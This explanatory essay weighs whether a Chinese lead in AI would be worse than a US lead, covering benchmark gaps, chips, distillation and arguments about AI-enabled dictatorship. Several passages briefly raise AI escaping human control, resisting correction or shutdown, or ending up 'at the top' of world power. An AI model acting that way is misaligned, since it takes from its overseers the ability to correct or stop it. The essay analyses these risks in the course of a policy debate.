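# Would a Chinese lead in AI be much worse than a US lead?

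## What exactly is being compared

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence (AI). Many people in American AI companies, the US government and the field of AI safety believe that the United States must stay ahead because a Chinese lead would be far worse for the world. Tomás B. (2025) complained in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, that such people treat this as an axiom, and asked whether anyone had written a justification. "CCP" is the Chinese Communist Party, which governs China, "USG" is the US government, and "AGI" is artificial general intelligence. The post named Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner. Tomás B., a citizen of neither country, did not find it obvious which side to support.

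A year later one of those companies, Anthropic, set out its reasons in *2028* (2026), a policy paper warning that authoritarian governments could use AI to repress citizens on a new scale and shift the balance of power among nations. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, replied that the company's position still rests on beliefs it does not question. Part of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people mean different things by "China", "lead" and "win".

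### The basic terms

AGI is an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set a higher bar, requiring it to match the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. It may be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs, a comparison from *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the order did not change the legal definition of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The phrase in a later US document may therefore refer to nothing more than an ordinary chatbot.

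Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. An aligned system can still do great harm if those people intend harm. Loss of control happens when an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or shut it down.

A lead is how many months sooner one country's best AI models reach a given level of ability than the other's. Brookings, an American think tank, puts the US lead at several months or more. Much of that lead comes from compute, the specialised chips and processing power that companies use to train and run models. The United States and its allies use export controls to limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps a follower catch up. So do open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

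### Four meanings of "China wins"

The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, criticises the idea behind that title, a contest with one finish line and one victor. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races, including a race to the bottom on safety that both countries should want to avoid. How bad a Chinese win would be depends on which of four meanings of "winning" is used.

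If China had the best models, that alone might change little. A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations supposes that the two countries reach AGI perhaps six months apart, and asks what would happen in those months to put the winner in a categorically different position. Anyone who fears a short lead has to name something that the leader could do during it and that the other side could not undo after catching up.

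China could lead in diffusion, the spread of AI into everyday use across an economy or an army. David Sacks, as White House adviser on AI, said America will have won if 80 percent of the world runs on American technology and lost if the same share runs on Chinese technology. According to Brookings, Chinese policymakers are also pursuing diffusion, not AGI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that such a contest can have several winners at once. Kahl and Mitre warn, however, that China could export surveillance and censorship along with cheap AI systems. People whose own governments wanted to buy such tools would be most exposed. American companies would lose sales and Washington would lose influence, but customers could later change suppliers, at a cost.

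China could gain military superiority, though the country with the better models won't necessarily be the one that gains it. Kahl and Mitre think China's policy of fusing civilian and military industry gives it a structural advantage in turning commercial technology into weapons, while American security agencies get new models late and buy slowly. A more basic obstacle, according to The Cipher Brief, a US security publication, is that most military AI works only with an internet connection, which an enemy would cut early in a war. Chinese military superiority would most affect Taiwan and China's other neighbours. It would not by itself let Beijing govern the United States, which has nuclear weapons.

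Or China could gain lasting control of the world. It would first need a decisive strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to impose its will on all rivals. It would also need lock-in, which means that AI makes a state of affairs, such as one party's rule, permanent or very hard to reverse. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea of a decisive advantage spread in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release, along with the beliefs that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly.

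Most of the alarm about a Chinese lead concerns this last meaning, while most of the everyday evidence (benchmark scores, factory robots, chip sales) is about the other three. An argument that goes from China's share of the world's robots to permanent Chinese rule is therefore missing a step.

### Two forks and four cases

Whether that step can be filled in depends on how AI develops.

One uncertainty is whether a lead brings a decisive strategic advantage or only a gradual one. Those who expect a decisive advantage argue that AGI could do the work of AI researchers, so each generation of models would build the next one faster. A lead of a few months could then widen into an enormous gap in ability, and from there into economic and military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the final steps of this argument. If AI capability is divided into numbered levels, proponents tend to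 imagine some level at which the leader dominates everyone one level below. Dominance may instead require a far larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15, and rivals can keep the gap small by distilling the leader's models, stealing them or sabotaging the data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rate AI companies' security against theft at two to three on a five-step scale, where only a five would hold off the best-resourced states. Wang, a writer quoted by the Lowy Institute, accepts that AI matters greatly but rejects the idea of a decisive advantage, and prefers to speak of winning "the AI future", which has no end point.

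These points make a lead of a few months weak evidence that a decisive advantage is coming, though they don't rule one out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that losing the race is much less frightening without such an advantage, because other nations together could resist the winner and might catch up in time.

The other uncertainty is whether people would keep control of the AI. Tomás B. assumed for the sake of argument that AGI would serve the national interest of the great power that built it, but privately doubted it. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could turn international relations from anarchy, in which no one stands above the states, into a hierarchy with itself at the top. If the AI escaped human control, they add, it would be at the top instead.

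| | People keep control of the AI | People lose control of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The lead brings a decisive advantage** | One country, or a group inside it, can impose its will on everyone. The leader's nationality matters most here. | The AI holds the advantage. Nationality matters mainly beforehand, if one country is likelier to lose control. |
| **The lead brings a gradual advantage** | Rivals can resist and catch up. Nationality matters by degree, above all to citizens, neighbours and customers of the leader. | Harm crosses borders, but others may be able to contain it. Nationality matters through openness about accidents and willingness to cooperate. |

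If one country gains a decisive advantage and humans still control the AI, no outside power can correct the leader, so the outcome depends on who gives the AI its orders and what they want. Which country leads is an imperfect guide to that. One commenter under Tomás B.'s post argued that any group in command of a superintelligence would also gain a decisive advantage over its fellow citizens, which would undo the checks that make a country democratic. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) questions whether a state that won such a race could stay internally stable. In this case, American institutions are a reason to prefer an American lead only to the extent that they would survive it.

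A gradual advantage under human control would look more like the present. Governments would have stronger tools for policing, propaganda, trade pressure and war, but they would still have to deal with rivals, allies and markets. In this case, a Chinese lead could be worse than a US lead, perhaps much worse for some groups of people, without being a catastrophe for the world.

If people lose control of an AI that has overwhelming power, it soon stops mattering which country built it. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, expected roughly the same range of outcomes whoever set off the explosion in AI ability. That holds only if both countries would be about equally careful. If one were much more likely to let a dangerous system loose, its lead would be worse for that reason, whatever its politics.

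Loss of control can also happen with weaker systems, in which case the rest of the world has time to respond. Learning of an accident quickly would help, so it matters how secretive a government is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a related danger that can arise even if AI systems do what they are told: competition pushes people to hand over one decision after another to AI until human institutions are no longer in control. This could happen whether the US or China leads.

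The two forks are not independent. The rapid self-improvement that would most plausibly turn a short lead into a decisive advantage would also make control harder to keep, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue. Nationality therefore matters most if progress is very fast and control still succeeds. That could happen, but it isn't safe to assume that being first would lead to it.

### Who would hold the power

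In the United States, private companies build the leading models, under laws they can contest in court. They can refuse government demands, but the government can punish them for it. In a recent dispute, Anthropic refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance in a contract with the Pentagon. According to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon then named the company a supply-chain risk, a power it had never before used against an American firm, and Anthropic sued.

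That relationship may not last. The White House's framework for vetting the strongest models before release is voluntary for now, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. In June 2026 Trump said the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposed any such control that month, while Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) demanded full public ownership in October. Several people who replied to Tomás B. expected either government to take charge of its country's AI projects once the systems became powerful enough.

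Chinese AI companies are also mostly private and compete hard with one another, but they operate under the authority of the CCP, which stands above the government, the courts and the army. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and its company law requires firms to accommodate party organisations. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market launch of the finance company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in public. In the most upvoted reply to Tomás B., Erich Grunewald wrote that the CCP lacks total control but has far more than Western governments, which face voters, judges and a free press. A Chinese company can disagree with officials or delay complying, but it is much less able than Anthropic to refuse openly and take the matter to a court that might rule in its favour.

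The terms "CCP AGI" and "USG AGI" are not quite parallel, because the CCP already commands China's companies, while the US government might one day command American ones.

It matters as much whether we are comparing governments, states or peoples. A government is the people now in office, while a state is the lasting body of courts, agencies and armed forces. The CCP's actions are evidence about the CCP, but poor evidence about what Chinese engineers value. A commenter called robo warned against treating a country as if it had a single view, since opinions vary more within countries than between them, but added that large bureaucracies average out some of that variety.

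The comparison also depends on which period of each government is meant. Several commenters observed that the case for American leadership seems to assume an earlier, more restrained US government. Another thought the best argument for America was that Trump must leave office. Tomás B. made the corresponding point about China, that the CCP has committed far larger crimes against its people within living memory but is now very different from what it was at its worst. A country's record over decades is a reasonable guide if AI advances gradually, but if power locks in at one moment, the people in office at that moment matter far more.

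### What a fair judgement needs

1. Say which meaning of "win" is at stake, and for whom the result would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate a nation's self-interest from what is best for the world. An American official may care about the first, while a citizen of Kenya or Brazil has reason to care only about the second.
2. Estimate how likely a Chinese lead is, and how long it would last.
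3. Give each of the four cases a probability, separately for a Chinese and an American lead. The leader's nationality can change how likely a case is as well as how it turns out.
4. Within each case, compare like with like: company with company, government with government, the same years, the same kind of conduct, and a range of possible leaders on both sides.
5. Add up the differences, and only then ask what policy follows. A race may itself change the probabilities.

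People usually go wrong at the fourth step, by comparing China at its worst with the United States at its best. They predict what Beijing would do with AGI from the camps in Xinjiang and the famine under Mao, but predict what Washington would do from the US Constitution. Similarly, some judge an alternative acceptable because it is less repressive than the Chinese state. In some replies to Tomás B., people make the opposite mistake and compare China's stated goal of shared prosperity with American inequality and wars.

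## Whether China is likely to take the lead

People often argue that China will not overtake the United States in building the best AI models because Chinese companies have too few advanced chips and far less money. Chinese companies also learn a great deal from American models, which helps them follow American companies but not necessarily pass them. And American labs increasingly use AI to do AI research, so the country with the best models may also improve them fastest.

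### Measuring a lag in months

In April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model called V4 Pro. The US government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), concluded that it was about eight months behind the best American models.

The method, item response theory, comes from exam scoring. The AI models are the students and the test tasks are the questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

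1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, or sets of tasks, and put the abilities on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

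To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI looked for an earlier American model about as capable as V4 Pro. It found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, eight months before V4 Pro.

The gap varied greatly between kinds of task:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
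| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |

DeepSeek's own results look better. On the benchmarks it chose to publish, V4 Pro was about level with American models only two months old. But DeepSeek admitted in its technical paper to trailing by three to six months, as Chris McGuire points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026).

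CAISI's figure is open to dispute too. It weights five subject areas equally, so hacking and abstract puzzles, where V4 Pro did badly, make up two-fifths of the score. The puzzles all come from one benchmark. The formula also treats every task as equally good at telling strong models from weak ones. The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the research group Epoch AI's index drops this assumption. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which has a stake in the answer, and outsiders can't rerun CAISI's private tests. But developers can't easily train their models on private tests, and CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance.

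Government testers also disagree about whether the gap is widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that it was, by CAISI's measure. The UK's AI Security Institute found that it was closing. The institute estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV.

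News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look small. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent by October. But a percentage gap in test scores doesn't measure how far behind China is in time. V4 Pro was only 3 points behind GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics because both were close to full marks, but it was 39 points behind in hacking, where neither was.

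### Kimi K3 and its successors

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and some observers concluded that the American lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in one public ranking and cost 40 percent less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

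scaling01 calculated the gap on two indexes and got two very different answers. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch AI's index it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Short coding problems and work as an agent make up 58 percent of the first index, and Kimi K3 was good at both. It was much weaker on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it scored below an American model seven months old. Forecasts depend on the index as well. If the trends of July had continued, Chinese models would have overtaken American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on Epoch AI's.

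These figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Another measure is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, in about March 2027, a gap of 11 months. This second measure is much less certain because it depends on a forecast, but it is closer to what people worry about, which is how much time the leader has to use an ability that nobody else has.

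The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better Chinese open-weight model had come out in the intervening 29 days. This kind of lag grows by a day every day and drops with each new release, so measuring it in launch week makes it look smaller than it usually is.

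The measured gap can also widen again when a test gets harder. In late October Artificial Analysis added more difficult tasks, many of them private, to its index. Kimi's latest model, which had ranked fourth in the world on the old version, came twelfth on the new one, with 47 points against 65 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. An AI entrepreneur who described the change in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are US models ahead again?"), an essay on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, thought the new test was probably fairer because it measures long and difficult work more than knowledge.

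Other estimates from November also gave the United States a larger lead. The writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months. Some Chinese developers share the concern. Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Z.AI, told a meeting in Beijing that the gap "may be widening", according to Egypt Independent.

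All these comparisons use released models, and American labs have stronger ones that they haven't released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. In the forum discussion *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, one person argued from benchmark scores that the gap was under two months. Another replied that it was about six months, because Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot probably released its models within a couple of weeks of finishing them.

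As of early December 2026, China's best public models are roughly three to nine months behind America's, depending on the task, and further behind the models American labs use internally.

### Chips and money

Compute is China's main handicap. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) puts the ratio at about nine to one. The gap between individual companies can be even larger. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

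Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to close this gap soon. Anthropic's paper *2028* cites an analysis in which the output of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, equals 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei can make more chips every year and still fall further behind, because Nvidia's output is growing faster.

Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese AI. Chinese government funding narrows the gap, but even with a high estimate of $56 billion for that year, the Chinese total is less than a quarter of American private investment. Engineers and electricity cost less in China, so the money buys more there, though probably not four times as much.

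China nonetheless refused to buy the H200, an Nvidia chip about a generation old, after Washington lifted its ban on selling it there, and gave priority to its own chip industry. That would be a strange choice if Beijing expected AGI within two years and wanted to get there first. It makes more sense if Beijing expects a contest lasting a decade or more, or cares less about AGI than many Americans assume.

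Chinese companies still depend on American chips for much of their best work. US officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips smuggled into China, McGuire writes, and DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. Other companies rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large-scale use of this kind. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

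One notable exception is LongCat 2.0, a model that the food-delivery company Meituan trained entirely on Chinese chips and released in June 2026. Gul (2026) reports in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that it soon became one of the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. So a company can train a useful model without Nvidia chips, but nobody has yet trained one of the world's best models that way.

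### How much Chinese labs learn from American models

The most valuable material for distillation is now records of a strong model doing long tasks, such as finding a bug in a large program and repeatedly trying and testing fixes. A developer can also have the strong model grade a weaker model's answers. Either way, the follower gets some of the benefit of the leader's compute without paying for it.

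Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had found more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 accounts, by groups linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation (training a model on another model's output) on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In July talks, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. It is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In November a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that Chinese organisations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways (carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown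 rivals*, 2026).

It is harder to tell how much distillation has helped. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. scaling01 noticed that Chinese labs had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute, but listed several possible reasons. Catching up is easier than discovering something new, because the leader has already shown what works. Labs can also train for the particular skills that a well-known index measures.

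The best evidence of how much distillation helped Chinese companies is what happened when American companies got better at blocking it. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the new rule on overseas compute could delay the model until early 2027 or later. This is one anonymous account of one model. If other companies have similar delays, it will be hard to argue that distillation was only a minor help.

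### Whether the leader pulls away

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, which could turn a steady lead into a growing one. In November 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. According to TMTPost, METR thought Anthropic's own use of AI was probably the main cause but couldn't rule out others.

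Suppose that a Chinese lab is seven months behind and keeps improving at the old speed, while the American leader starts improving 1.9 times as fast. After a year, the Chinese lab will be where the leader was about nine months earlier, but at the old speed it will need almost 18 months to reach the leader's current level. Most headlines report the first figure, which would hardly show that the leader was pulling away.

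This example leaves out what helps followers. Chinese labs also use AI in their research, including American models, and ideas spread through published papers and people who change jobs. A shortage of chips for experiments may also limit how much research speeds up, although the shortage would hurt China more. If the speed-up is real and lasts, it is the strongest reason to think China won't catch up. But it has been visible for only about a year, and at one company.

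### How China could lead anyway

Three companies compete to build the best model in the United States, while dozens in China build good ones, including a phone maker, a search company and a university spin-off. Gul argues that this makes China harder to beat, because the failure of one or two companies would not matter much and a surprise could come from any of them. CAISI noticed the same growing depth when it tested an earlier Kimi model in November 2025. But all these companies have to share a small supply of chips. If Beijing made them pool their compute, it could build something larger, but would lose some of the competition that Gul sees as an advantage.

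Price is another Chinese strength. A technology executive quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. Few American open-weight models compete with the Chinese ones. The best American open-weight model on 3 December, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro by Raschka's measure. Michael Horowitz writes in the Council on Foreign Relations commentary that Chinese models have more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. He adds that cheap, adequate models may matter more for national power than the best ones.

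However, the price advantage is smaller than it looks. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more than a small American model of similar ability, depending on the benchmark. According to the essay in TMTPost, some newer models from OpenAI and Google compete well on both ability and cost per task.

China might also take the lead through industry. It generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. If the greatest benefits of AI come from running factories, ports and building sites, the country with the most of these could gain the most, even with models a few months old. Experience from using AI there could then improve both the robots and the models. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that China's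 open AI strategy reinforces its industrial dominance. Industrial capacity also determines how quickly a country can replace drones, ships and ammunition in a long war.

Abundant electricity makes it easier to run less efficient chips, but it won't make up for a shortage of chips on its own. China's industrial advantage is more solid. It would also take effect more slowly than a sudden leap in AI ability and be easier to see coming, so other countries would have time to respond. A very capable AI could help the United States rebuild its industry by supplying expertise the country has lost, but putting the machines, materials and power lines in place would still take years.

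### Ding's evidence on diffusion

An industrial lead requires ordinary companies to adopt AI, and Ding argues in ChinAI that China is bad at this. Most companies get their AI through the cloud, and although China has large cloud providers such as Alibaba, its businesses use cloud computing at only half the American rate. Ding also disagrees with Kahl and Mitre about China's military. In a forthcoming paper, he finds that China is well behind the United States in efficiently sharing technology, facilities and staff between the military and industry.

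More generally, Ding argues that important technologies spread slowly everywhere. He studied more than ten of them for his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and supply rather than new weapons. AI also seems to require changes in how people work. When three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, for a while they had to spend every Friday cleaning up the AI's bad work. A whole economy or army would need much longer to adjust.

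Ding's figures are evidence that a country with good models and many factories won't automatically combine the two. But cloud adoption is only a rough guide to AI adoption, since a factory can run an open-weight model on its own computers. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because a capable agent can help install itself. One reader of ChinAI objected that Ding hardly considers that progress could be very rapid.

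Slow diffusion would not necessarily favour the United States either. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead of a few months today matters little, and China has time to build up its own chip industry. Ding warns that export controls may encourage it to do so.

### If American labs slowed down

Most forecasts assume that American labs will keep going at full speed. Some people in those labs now want to slow down to make time for safety work, which raises the question of what China would do meanwhile. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (1 December 2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that forecasters should estimate the gap that would exist if the United States slowed down.

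The abilities of Chinese models come partly from Chinese chips, talent and data, and partly from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research. A slowdown would affect the homegrown and American parts very differently.

If Chinese labs were seven months behind and American labs stopped improving their models for a year, the outcome would depend on how much Chinese progress comes from American models. If none of it does, Chinese labs would catch up after seven months and be five months ahead by the end of the year. If all of it does, they would approach the American level and then stop improving. The actual share is somewhere in between, and nobody has measured it. Z.AI's delay suggests that Chinese labs do depend on American models, but they also do original work. Even McGuire,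 who thinks that export controls are working, credits DeepSeek with a design that handles very long texts at a fraction of the previous model's cost.

Parrack thinks the United States could slow down without losing its real advantage, which is compute. As AI takes over more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, so it can speed up again when it chooses. He considers three ways this could go wrong. China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, export controls might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident and see China pull ahead. With a nine-to-one American advantage in compute, a Chinese project that used all of China's compute would match an American company with a ninth of America's. Pooling could therefore bring China level with a single American company, but not with several that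 worked together.

A Chinese lead in the best models therefore looks unlikely over the next two years or so, as long as American labs keep going and the controls on chips hold. It becomes more plausible if either changes, or if progress slows enough for China to build up its own chip industry. A Chinese lead in cheap open-weight models already exists, and one in industrial AI is a serious possibility. The forecast about the best models would be in trouble if several of these things happened:

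- A Chinese model is the first in the world to reach a new level on private tests that its developer did not choose.
- Chinese labs keep releasing models within two or three months of the American frontier, despite the blocks on distillation and the rule on overseas compute.
- A company trains one of the world's best models entirely on Chinese chips.
- Huawei's output rises as a share of Nvidia's in 2027 when it should have fallen, or large-scale smuggling and looser export rules have the same effect.
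- The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic fades, or Chinese labs achieve a similar one without American models.
- Chinese businesses catch up with American ones in their use of cloud computing and AI.
- American labs slow down for many months and Chinese models keep improving at their old pace.

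## The argument that a Chinese lead would be catastrophic

The people whom Tomás B. accused of treating their view as an axiom have given reasons for it, but have scattered them over several long essays. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, made the case in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 series Situational Awareness. Dario Amodei has returned to it several times since October 2024, and his company Anthropic made it again in *2028* in May 2026. They differ on some points, but together their argument has five premises:

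1. The country with the best AI gains great military and economic power, perhaps enough to dominate every other country.
2. AI frees a dictator from the need for human enforcers.
3. A dictatorship that doesn't need human enforcers can last forever.
4. If China led, the CCP would extend this kind of rule beyond China.
5. A US lead would prevent this, and the United States would not do the same thing itself.

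Anthropic competes with Chinese companies, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* noted that Anthropic released the paper during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. The commercial interest and the timing are good reasons to check the argument, but they don't make its premises false.

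### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic expects that by 2028 there will be what Amodei calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model, each working faster than any human. According to Fortune (2026), he compares it to a country with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel Prize winners.

In Anthropic's first scenario, the United States stops chip smuggling, closes foreign data centres to Chinese labs, blocks distillation and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. China doesn't match the 2028 American models until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set the rules for AI. Chinese AI companies have few foreign customers outside a small group of autocracies.

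In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts AI faster than the United States. Its military hackers get further into vital infrastructure in most countries, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across much of the developing world.

Anthropic's introduction mentions China "even overtaking America", but this doesn't happen in the detailed second scenario. The scenario therefore mostly supports the view that a close race is worse than a large American lead, rather than the view that a Chinese lead is worse than an American one. The gap in the bad scenario is also about the same as the actual gap in December 2026, so if 2028 turned out much worse than today, it would be because the models could do much more or because China used them better.

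Amodei fears even a tie between the two countries. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he argued that if both had equally good systems, China could devote more talent, money and attention to military uses of AI. Together with its industrial base, this might give China the lead in everything else. China's factories support this argument, though Ding's evidence that the country is slow to adopt new technology counts against it.

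### How much power a lead would give

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, which could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led forces in the 1991 Gulf War, whose weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. They defeated Iraq's army, one of the largest in the world, in a 100-hour ground war, destroying more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31.

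If a century of progress happened in a decade, a two-year lead would amount to 20 years of military technology, about the gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. A lead of three to nine months would amount to between two and a half and seven and a half years, which is a real but much smaller advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks even months could be decisive if AI research sped up explosively, because the first superintelligences might disable an enemy's forces by hacking alone.

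Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. That is a gap of several centuries, far more than Aschenbrenner expects from a similar lead. Neither derives his figure from evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong post *China won't win the AI race* called the idea of a decisive advantage "tremendously underexamined".

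Aschenbrenner believes an AI lead could overcome nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), is less certain that deterrence would fail, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it. He adds that a country might take over others through surveillance and propaganda alone, leaving no clear moment to threaten a nuclear response.

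Anthropic gives a more modest example of what a country could do with a short lead. Its model Claude Mythos Preview can find weaknesses in software and combine them into an attack. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had it, causing serious harm, though far short of world domination. Ding thinks this concern has some validity, because Chinese rules may require labs to report such weaknesses to the government, though it is unclear whom the rules cover. Defenders with an equally good model could later fix many of the weaknesses, but they couldn't get back secrets that had already leaked.

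### Rule without human enforcers

The premise about enforcers is the strongest part of the argument. A dictator needs thousands or millions of people to read everyone's letters, arrest protesters and guard prisons, and any of them can refuse, work slowly, warn the victims or change sides.

Regimes have fallen when soldiers refused to defend them. In February 1917, soldiers in Petrograd whom the tsar had ordered to put down protests joined them instead, and he gave up the throne within days. In December 1989, the Romanian army changed sides, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu fled the same day. Civilians' refusal to work can matter too. When right-wing plotters seized Berlin in March 1920, many civil servants refused to work for them, workers went on strike, and the coup collapsed in less than a week.

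In 1989 General Xu Qinxian, the commander of the 38th Army, refused an order to impose martial law on the protesters in Beijing. A six-hour video of his trial appeared online in November 2025, and Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) presented a full translation. Xu argued that the students were mixed in with the public, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). The army carried out the crackdown without him, so a single refusal, even by a general, was not enough to stop it.

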